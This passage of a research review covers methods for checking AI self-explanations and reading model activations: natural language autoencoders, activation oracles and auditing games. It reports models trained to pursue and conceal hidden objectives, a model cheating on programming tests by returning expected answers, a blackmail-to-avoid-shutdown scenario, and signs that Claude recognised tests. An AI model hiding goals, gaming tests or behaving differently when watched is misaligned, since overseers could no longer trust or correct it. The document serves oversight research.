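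Hong and Roth also used two language models as judges. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger judge's by about 15. The researchers say the stronger judge gained less because it already predicted well and had less room to improve. When the altered question included an extra fact, for example, the stronger judge was right 63 percent of the time without an explanation and the weaker one 41 percent. The judges could decline to guess, so some of the gain may come from explanations making them more willing to guess.

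Mayne and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Their two strongest predictors gained about 5 points, while the other three gained 11 or 12. The stronger predictors had less room to improve, but that can't fully explain the difference. Their normalised gain, which adjusts for room to improve, was also lower, at about 24 percent compared with 33 to 36 percent for the others. (These figures are calculated from the reported accuracies.) Stronger predictors may be able to work out for themselves much of what weaker ones learn from an explanation.

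Explanations help partly by correcting readers' habitual mistakes about whether a model's answer will change. Hong and Roth's judges tended to assume that the model would repeat its first answer, and explanations usually reduced this tendency. Mayne and colleagues' predictors often made the opposite mistake, expecting the answer to change when it didn't. Explanations roughly halved these errors for the three weaker predictors.

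### Which explanations help most?

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, also by Hong and Roth, compared self-explanations with its templates, which quote influential parts of the input. GPT-5-mini predicted how three small open models would answer questions about short passages.

| What GPT-5-mini saw | Increase in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18 to 24 |
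| The most influential sentence, quoted in a template | 10 to 17 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3 to 4 |
| The most influential word, quoted in a template | −1 to 1 |

Chains of thought helped most, but this may be partly because they contained answers. In one example, the new question asked when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded, and the chain of thought already stated that the passage didn't mention such an office, so GPT-5-mini had little left to infer.

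Other studies rank the explanations differently. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between chains of thought and post-hoc explanations, nor did Hong and Roth in their experiment with judges. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen models wrote for users were more helpful than their chains of thought. The prompt asked for the most important factors, and the explanations averaged 135 words, compared with 722 for the chains of thought. A chain of thought may contain more information, but a reader has to find the relevant part.

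### Can a model say what would change its answer?

A person turned down by a model often wants to know what would have changed the result. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can answer this question. They used three simple prediction tasks, such as predicting whether a person earns over $50,000 from only their age and education. Because each task used so few facts, they could ask a model about every combination and map exactly where its answer changed.

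They then asked the model to alter a case so that it would have answered differently, and tested the altered case in a fresh conversation. On the income task, these changes reversed the answer 97 percent of the time, averaged over seven models. But the changes were often far larger than necessary. When asked what would make it value a house at over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 described the largest house the task allowed in 46 percent of its answers, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Such a house is very likely to get the valuation over $1.5 million, but the answer doesn't tell a homeowner whether adding a second bathroom would be enough.

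When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse the answer, the models changed too little. On the income task, only 36 percent of the changes now reversed it. No model found the smallest change more than 32 percent of the time on any task.

The models' answers were stable enough to predict. When the researchers reworded the income task 50 times for one model, 91 percent of its failed changes failed under every wording. The reasoning models could also measure the size of a change almost perfectly. But the models did not seem to try to predict their own answers. In 30 chains of thought that the researchers read, a DeepSeek model never tried to work out how it would respond to the altered case, and wrote as if some other system would decide. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21 to 23 percent.

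These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The result is compatible with the gains in the later study. An explanation that cites age as a factor helps a reader guess the model's answer for a much younger patient, even if the model can't predict whether its answer would change at 52 or at 58.

### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

A sensible explanation might help a reader predict a model's answers even if another model wrote it. To test whether models have privileged access to themselves, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain in predicting the original model's answers fell in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent.

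For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on how recently she had joined, and Claude's focused on her low pay and junior position for her age and education. In the altered version, she had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got each model's new answer right when they were given that model's own explanation, and wrong when they were given the other model's.

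The self-explanations therefore contained a little information specific to each model, but other models' explanations still provided about nine tenths of the gain. The passage experiment by Hong and Roth had a similar result. Llama's chains of thought raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24 points when it was predicting Llama's own answers, and by 18 points on average when it was predicting other models' answers.

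Mayne and colleagues' comparison also put the outside models at a disadvantage. Each explained its own answer, which happened to match the target's, without having studied the target's behavior. An outside model that had read a thousand of GPT-5.2's answers might explain the next one as well as GPT-5.2 could. Li, Guo and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training copies of a target and outside models on the same experimental results. The copies usually did better, although an earlier version of one target did as well as that target's copy.

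In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues reported evidence against privileged access in work on tools for finding out why a model misbehaved. Their findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Mayne and colleagues or Li and colleagues, because the tasks differ. In Mayne and colleagues' test, a model only has to indicate which facts mattered to an answer it has just given. Li and colleagues' models learned to answer a few fixed kinds of question about themselves. An auditor asks a more open question, why something happened, and an outside model may be able to find the cause in the same record. A model's small advantage in describing how it weighs age against cholesterol may not carry over to that task.

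For an overseer, the size of self-explanation's advantage matters more than whether it exists. If an outside model's explanation is nearly as informative as the model's own, the overseer can get a second account from a system with no incentive to make the first look good, and look into the cases where the two disagree.

### Motives that appear elsewhere

A high normalised gain shows that explanations help with inputs close to the original one. Suppose a company uses a model to approve invoices, and the model's explanation is that it rejects any without a receipt. Testers change the amounts and dates and remove some receipts, and the explanation predicts every decision. But the model also approves anything from one supplier. The explanation will get a perfect score unless the testers happen to include that supplier.

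Testing explanations on inputs that differ more from the original helps only up to a point. When Mayne and colleagues allowed more facts to change, the gain fell steadily, as expected if an explanation describes a single decision. A low gain on very different inputs is therefore weak evidence that the model has a hidden motive.

The models in these experiments also had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. Mayne and colleagues say it is an open question whether their explanations would stay faithful if a model were trying to hide its reasoning. A model could also behave differently if it recognised the test. The researchers found clear signs that a model had done so in only six of more than 145,000 explanations, and in four of those Gemini 3 Pro had identified the diabetes data. They warn that average faithfulness over many questions may not be enough where a single failure would be dangerous.

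Planted hints have an advantage here because the experimenter can choose which influence to test, including a rare one. Hase and Potts' training also made models much more likely to report being influenced by such hints. But the experimenter must first suspect the right influence, and someone who had never thought of the supplier would not have planted a hint about it.

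## Can text generated from a model's activations be trusted?

Researchers can also train one model to turn another model's activations into text, so that overseers don't have to rely on what that model writes about itself. This text contains real information about the activations, including words a model has learned to keep secret. But it contains many invented details too, because the training rewards text that identifies an activation, even if it describes the activation incorrectly. Nobody can directly check claims in the text about what a model believes.

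### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) make one from a copy of the target model. They run the target on some text and record its activations. They then give the copy a row of placeholder symbols followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and add one recorded activation to the copy's own activations at each placeholder. The copy isn't given the text, so it has to answer from the activations.

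Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about an instruction that the target had received, such as what tone to use
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement in it is true
- predicting the words just before or after the place where the activations came from

Researchers then tested an oracle on models that others had trained to play a guessing game. Each of these models gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never states it. The oracle's training had not included activations from such models. The oracle named the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading activations.

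Oracles have two drawbacks. Researchers can train them only on questions with known answers, and a question can suggest its own answer. For example, an oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" might answer yes because the idea sounds plausible.

### From activation to text and back

In May 2026, Anthropic released a method that needs neither questions nor correct answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. One turns an activation into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text. The better the rebuilt activation, the better the text counts as an explanation. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is the pair of models, and the training works as follows:

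1. The target model reads a large amount of text. Researchers keep the target frozen, which means that training never changes it, and record its activations at one layer, often about two thirds of the way through.
2. The verbaliser, which starts as a copy of the target, receives one activation in the place where a word would normally go. It writes an explanation of a few short passages.
3. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the target's layers up to the chosen one. It reads only the explanation and produces a list of numbers.
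4. The closer this list is to the original activation, the more reward the verbaliser gets. Training makes high-scoring explanations more likely and also adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its errors.

This training doesn't work from scratch, because a plain copy of the target model has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model must be "thinking" about at the point where each snippet stopped. They then trained the verbaliser to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. The verbaliser's first examples were therefore Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking, and a penalty during the later training keeps its writing close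 to this early style. In some early experiments without the supervised start, the text turned into gibberish even as reconstruction improved.

Researchers measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ is the rebuilt one and $\bar h$ is the average of all activations. If always guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Anthropic's NLAs typically reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial supervised training and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

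In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before Claude wrote the next line, the NLA's explanation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. Claude's next line ended with "a starving rabbit". The explanation also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit". About half the time it switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house". The word "rabbit" in the explanation therefore corresponded to something that affected what Claude wrote, even though other parts of the explanation were invented.

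### Signs that Claude suspected a test

Developers test new models in staged scenarios, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Claude sometimes writes that it suspects a test, and Anthropic used NLAs to look for suspicion that it hadn't written down. In one scenario, Claude learns that it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4.6 declined, and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA explanation contained the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

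To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated explanations at 50 random positions in each of Claude's responses. Another language model judged whether each explanation referred to a test. A response counted as showing signs of awareness if at least one of its 50 explanations did.

| Setting | Responses with signs of awareness |
|---|---|
| Tests of destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files | 16% |
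| SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems | 26% |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

Claude never wrote in the destructive-coding responses that it suspected it was being tested. The real conversations came from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

The percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. If positive explanations were scattered at random, only about 1 in 290 explanations would need to be positive for 16 percent of responses to count. The contrast with real conversations is more informative, because under 1 percent of responses counted there under the same rule, which would correspond to fewer than 1 in 5,000 explanations being positive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the measure is useful for comparing settings but doesn't give the actual probability that Claude believes it is in a test.

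There is no independent record of Claude's beliefs to check these figures against. Researchers could ask Claude afterwards whether it had suspected a test, but it might work this out only when asked, or answer dishonestly. In the blackmail scenario, Claude sometimes wrote down its suspicion, which allows a partial check. The NLA explanations showed signs of awareness less often than Claude's written responses did. One reason is that the explanations came from only 50 positions in a response thousands of words long. But even explanations from positions right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

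Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used three indirect checks instead:

- They compared tests with real use, and found more signs of awareness in the tests.
- They added a pattern to Claude's activations that they had derived from prompts about being tested. Signs of awareness became more common, and subtracting the pattern made them less common.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone in a laboratory. The signs became less common or stayed the same in all 11, although some of the differences could be due to chance.

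Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that something in Claude's activations differs between tests and real use, but point out that it needn't be a belief. An activation that registered artificial wording or a benchmark's format would give the same results on all three checks. This matters in practice because the judging rule counted the phrase "Consistent with swebench task format" as a sign of awareness, and a model could recognise a familiar type of problem without concluding anything about who is watching. The figures are good evidence that Claude's internal state differs in tests, but weaker evidence that Claude suspected a test in 16 or 26 percent of them.

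### Useful text with unsupported claims

Anthropic also released NLAs for four open models, which let other researchers measure how often the explanations are wrong. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations in two ways. First, they gave a language model only the explanation and had it answer questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense, or pick the text's true continuation from ten options. Second, they had a language model label each claim in the explanation as supported, contradicted or unsupported by the original text.

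| Target model | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

Readers could therefore recover a lot of true information from text that was mostly unsupported. One source text was about the singer Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave his real name as "Kristopher Ellis", then "Scott Gellell", then "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but a reader would learn that the passage is about someone's real name, and the last two resemble "Grizzell". The readers in this study were language models, so people might learn less from such text or be more easily misled by it.

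A claim that the text doesn't support may still be true of the model. At the end of the couplet's first line, the NLA mentioned a rabbit. The text contained no rabbit at that point, so a comparison with the text would have marked the claim as unsupported, but Claude went on to write about one. The 76 to 93 percent may therefore include some claims that are true of the model's internal state. This is a weaker defense of the three different names for the same singer.

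Lek and colleagues also trained new NLAs on three open models to see how the errors develop. As reconstruction improved, the explanations got better at conveying specific facts, such as whether Alice lent Bob a book or Bob lent one to Alice. But confabulation and bad writing also increased, and an index combining the two correlated strongly with the FVE (0.78 to 0.96). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The two studies used different models and judges, but neither found that better reconstruction made the claims more accurate.

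### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction does not test whether an explanation is true. Rebuilding an activation requires identifying it, and a text can identify an activation while being wrong about what it does. They imagine an explanation with two parts: that the activation responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", and that the model is trying to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the second part would not lower the reconstruction score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction.

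Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an earlier experiment, in which Claude had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers found a pattern in its activations that seemed to stand for Texas. When they replaced it with a pattern for California, Claude answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This experiment could have refuted the researchers' explanation, whereas a reconstruction score can't refute an explanation's claims about what an activation does.

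Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, independently developed a similar method and saw the same problem. He generated descriptions of 1,000 activations and turned each description back into an activation. The closest match among the originals was the right one 95.7 percent of the time. Yet the descriptions were often wrong. For a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, the description had Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev concludes that the matching shows that the conversion to text and back works, but not that the descriptions are good.

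Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that reconstruction depends on whether an explanation's claims are true. Removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones. But false claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if staying close to the subject improves reconstruction. All of these claims were about the text, so the test can't show whether claims about Claude's thinking are true. The "rabbit" experiment is better evidence of that, because the researchers changed an activation and watched what Claude did. Šekrst and Geld note that this evidence came from the intervention and that the reconstruction score alone would not have provided it.

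*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a more general version of the argument. Suppose a verbaliser swapped the words "honest" and "deceptive", and the reconstructor learned to swap them back. Every reconstruction score would stay the same, but anyone who took the text at face value would be misled. No reconstruction score can therefore guarantee that a reader will understand the text correctly.

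In practice, private codes don't seem to be the main problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly. Denamganaï found signs of a private code in one of two NLAs, but both failed his main test.

In that test, a language model read an NLA explanation and tried to pick out the true account of a conversation from false ones that differed in one or two details. Denamganaï scored this reader on a scale from 0, for doing no better than with an explanation of another conversation, to 100 percent, for a perfect ranking. The reader scored 12 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 percent for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92 to 100 percent when it read the conversation itself. The explanations did little to help the reader tell which details were true, but they were good for identifying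 the conversation. When readers only had to work out which conversation an account belonged to, they scored 58 to 74 percent for Qwen.

Most overseers could read the conversation anyway, but they couldn't tell from it whether a hint had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, so Denamganaï also tested whether the NLA explanations would reveal this. A simple statistical classifier could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and readers could learn little about its influence from them.

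### Rewarding more than a single best guess

Lek and colleagues found another weakness in the reward. In their example, each activation is an arrow of length 1 that points right, left, up or down with equal probability. If an arrow points right and the verbaliser writes "horizontal", the description is true and rules out half of the possibilities, so it should earn some reward.

The reconstructor, however, has to give one answer. If it reads "horizontal" and answers "right", the squared error is 0 when the arrow points right and 4 when it points left, an average of 2. If it has no explanation and answers "right", the errors for the four directions are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. No other answer does better in either case. In general, the lowest possible average error is

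$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu \rVert,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all the activations that fit the explanation. Right and left cancel out, and so do all four directions together, so $\mu$ is zero both times. The true statement earns no more than an empty one.

Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the explanation and a copy of the activation with random noise added, and trains it to remove the noise. Suppose the noise has turned the arrow so that it points halfway between right and up. Without an explanation, the best guess would lie between the two. The word "horizontal" rules out up, so the reconstructor can move its guess to the right and make a smaller error. The verbaliser's reward combines the errors at many levels of noise, so "horizontal" now gets a higher reward than an empty explanation.

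Lek and colleagues trained both kinds of NLA on the same three models.

| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, ordinary NLA | Unsupported or contradicted claims, Flow-NLA | Questions answered correctly, ordinary NLA | Questions answered correctly, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

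The share of unsupported claims was 9 to 17 percentage points lower with Flow-NLA, and its explanations were about as informative and had fewer writing faults. But 61 to 73 percent of the claims were still unsupported or contradicted. Like the old reward, the new one doesn't check claims against anything. The example with the arrows explains why a true statement might go unrewarded, but not why false statements should become rarer. Lek and colleagues also caution that the two methods differed in some technical details, so the reward may not account for the whole improvement.

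Ordinary training raised the share of unsupported claims by at most 11 points, so most of them were already present after the supervised start. The starting examples therefore deserve as much attention as the reward. Denamganaï describes a July 2026 report in which Michael Zhang and Alex Turner deliberately started an NLA on examples that taught it to make implausible claims. That NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well as a standard one, but only about a tenth as many of its claims were plausible. According to Lek and colleagues, Zhang and Turner also found that normally started NLAs made less plausible claims as training went on.

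This result strongly supports Šekrst and Geld's argument, since two NLAs can describe the same activations very differently and score about equally well. It also suggests that an NLA's explanations sound sensible partly because Claude's summaries did. If those summaries tended to describe a model as planning or suspecting things, the NLA might have learned to do the same.

Another approach is to reward accuracy directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final stage of training in which a language model rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised verifiably false ones. The explanations became much more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. When the researchers used this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges. The reward also covers only claims that someone can check against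 the text, so a verbaliser could learn to get names and dates right and still be wrong about what the model was planning.

### Does the text only repeat the conversation?

An activation contains a lot of information about the words the target model has just read. A verbaliser, which is a model trained to describe activations, might use that information to guess the nearby text and then comment on it. An overseer who already has the conversation would learn nothing new. The description could also contain conclusions that the target model never reached. Chalnev warns that a verbaliser that recognises a mathematics problem may solve it itself, and a reader would have no way to tell whether the answer came from the activation.

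*Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested this objection on the oracles released by Karvonen and colleagues. The researchers gave a Qwen model pairs of problems, one complete and one with a fact missing. For example, one version gave the length and width of a swimming pool and the other gave only its floor area. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that fitted both versions. The words were the same, but the model's internal state should have been different. In 53 of the 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict for both versions on whether information was missing, and it never correctly named the missing fact.

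The same researchers found one sign that oracles detect more than words. They added a "pirate" pattern to the model's activations that was too weak to change its writing noticeably. A language model that read only the writing detected no difference, but the oracle did. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that training oracles on data designed to keep them from succeeding by restating text made them modestly less vague and less likely to make things up.

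Models with secret words provide the clearest test for NLAs, because the word never appears in the conversation. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, used 12 such models, made by training three versions of each of four open models to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow". They gave all three versions the same prompts and used Anthropic's released verbalisers without further training. The explanations named a model's own secret word at 12 to 25 percent of positions, and another model's word at no more than 2.8 percent. The verbalisers could not have produced this difference by only restating the prompts, since these were the same for all three versions.

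In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of each secret-word model and used an NLA to describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the models. An auditor who still has the earlier version of a model could use the same approach to find out what further training has changed.

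These experiments show that NLAs can convey information that isn't in the text. But the models were trained to build every hint around a single word, which probably makes that word unusually prominent in their activations. A motive that affects only a few decisions might be much harder to find.

Bazzani and Mossing looked for less artificial hidden knowledge. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the original text. The activations seem to contain information that Qwen can't easily report, although the verbaliser may have inferred some of it itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, was far more accurate from the original text alone. An overseer with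 a stronger model may therefore not need an NLA for such questions, but there is no stronger model to use when checking the most capable one available.

### Using the text as a lead

Anthropic advises people to read NLA explanations for their general themes and to confirm anything important in another way. The errors that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found are consistent with this advice. For a text about Korean history, the NLA correctly identified the subject as the records of the Joseon dynasty but was wrong that the text named a particular chronicle. Claims that recurred at several nearby positions were also more likely to be true. Likewise, each model's own secret word recurred far more often than the others.

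Checking for repetition means generating and reading many explanations. An NLA in Anthropic's experiments writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for every position it explains, so explaining every position becomes impractical for conversations longer than about ten thousand tokens. Torrielli and colleagues found that in three of their four sets of conversations, explaining a well-chosen 5 percent of positions was nearly as likely to turn up an explanation about the threat as explaining all of them. Choosing positions using only the conversation's layout usually worked better than choosing them using signals from the model's computation.

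It isn't always possible to confirm a claim in another way, and Šekrst and Geld observe that Anthropic's advice to do so works best where people need it least. Researchers who suspect that a model has planned a rhyme can change the activation and see what the model writes. If they suspect a hidden goal, they may not know what behaviour to look for. In experiments, they can compare the NLA's account with a goal deliberately trained into the model, but for a model in ordinary use they have no known goal to compare it with.

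## Do explanation tools help auditors find why a model misbehaved?

Tools that turn a model's activations into text have helped auditors uncover motives and habits that researchers deliberately trained into the model. But when models made mistakes in ordinary conversations, the same tools did not help another model predict what would change the mistaken model's behaviour. One likely reason is that deliberate training leaves unusual content in the activations, while the cause of an ordinary mistake is often already visible in the prompt.

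### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and auditors try to find the flaw without knowing what it is. Because the first group knows the answer, it can measure how much a tool improves the auditors' performance. Researchers call this improvement uplift.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained the target, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, on machine-written documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which predict people's ratings during training. According to the documents, reward models have 52 faulty preferences, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the target to exploit 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. It also began to exploit the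 other five, and new ones described in a prompt, so it had learned a general objective of scoring well with reward models.

Four teams looked for this motive. Two of them could use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which pick out features in a model's activations.

| Team | Access | Found the motive | Hours until the key discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data, SAEs | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
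| 2 | Model, training data, SAEs | Yes | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Model, training data | Yes | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model | No | Over 14 | Over 70 |

All three successful teams found the invented documents in the training data, where they accounted for one text in 10,000. The fastest auditor gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which SAE features responded, one of which led to the documents. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search by meaning would have turned up the same documents, so in this case the SAE worked mainly as a search tool. The SAE might not help if no document stated the motive. The teams' times are weak evidence about which tools work best, since there were only four teams and they differed in size and background.

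Anthropic later tested whether NLAs could reveal the same motive without the training data, this time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. Anthropic reports that the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with NLAs and less than 3 percent without them, even with other tools for reading activations. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found an NLA explanation that described this as a known reward-model bias. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, NLAs helped the auditor connect odd behaviours to a common motive but did not significantly increase the number of behaviours it found.

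The auditor still failed at least 85 percent of the time. The researchers had also trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias, an advantage most auditors would lack. NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. NLAs also added nothing when the auditor could search only the texts from the first stage of training, which included the invented documents, because searching already worked well. They did help when the auditor could also search the data from later training and mostly searched that instead. Anthropic calls the game "a toy model of misalignment" and interprets the result cautiously.

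### Fifty-six hidden behaviours

A tool that works on one target model may fail on others. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore made 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or criticising AI regulation. They taught each model its behaviour with either example conversations that showed it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions.

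Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each target 16 times with each tool. It could submit ten guesses per audit, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without reading any activations. With this tool, a second model wrote many openings, and the target continued them as plain text outside the usual chat format.

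Tools that read or altered activations helped with only one type of target.

| How the target learned the behaviour | Training against confessing | Average change in success with activation tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | Under 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Individual tools sometimes made a large difference. The auditor found one target model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's activations. But the auditor found it in 15 attempts with each of two tools that didn't use activations.

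Auditors also failed to use good evidence. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the expected test answers. The SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Other tools created false leads. When the researchers adjusted a target's activations to make it more honest, it often reported faults it didn't have. The auditor investigated these, and its success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

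### Investigating ordinary mistakes

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. Their automated method, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

1. Sample: the target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. Screen: Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, flags unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question for detecting it.
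3. Investigate: Opus edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and collects 30 new answers to each version. Another model uses the yes-or-no question to count how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Verify: a separate judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, to explain an animation script. The script's randomNum(max, min) function picks a random whole number from 0 to max - 1, then adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that it returns 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers.

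When the investigator renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers. With "upper" and "lower", it made the mistake 57 percent of the time. Removing the rest of the script made no real difference. A comment explaining what the inputs did reduced the error rate only to 73 percent. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

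Karvonen and colleagues used claims about single edits as the answer key, rather than the investigator's written account of a cause, which may be incomplete or partly wrong. Each claim was that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out everything in between.

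For example, the claim about renaming the inputs to "a" and "b" is true, because the rate fell by 83 points. A claim that removing the rest of the script would matter is false, because the rate rose only from 87 to 93 percent. The false claims are plausible because the investigator thought the edit in each one was worth testing.

### No uplift over reading the transcript

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a claim and asked how likely the claim was to be true. In some conditions, it could also use one tool up to five times. They repeated the test with two other companies' models as predictors. The table covers 1,294 claims about Gemma and shows how often a randomly chosen true claim got a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

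| The predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same when Qwen3-8B was the target, with or without a chain of thought. Letting Opus use the tools more often didn't help, nor did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings. Unfamiliarity with the tools probably doesn't explain the result, because Karvonen led the work that introduced activation oracles and the three co-authors had all worked on NLAs.

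The NLA explanations explicitly stated that the edited feature caused the behaviour for only three of 479 true claims (0.6 percent). They usually mentioned both, but the predictor had to guess whether one had caused the other. They hinted at a causal link for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones. Most of these hints repeated what the transcript already showed, and adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its score by only 0.001.

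The tools did change individual predictions, sometimes for the better. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. Opus had to judge the claim that Gemma would change its recommendation if the user added that the chatbot must answer in natural language. The NLA explanations gave no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, so Opus correctly predicted that the added requirement would make no difference.

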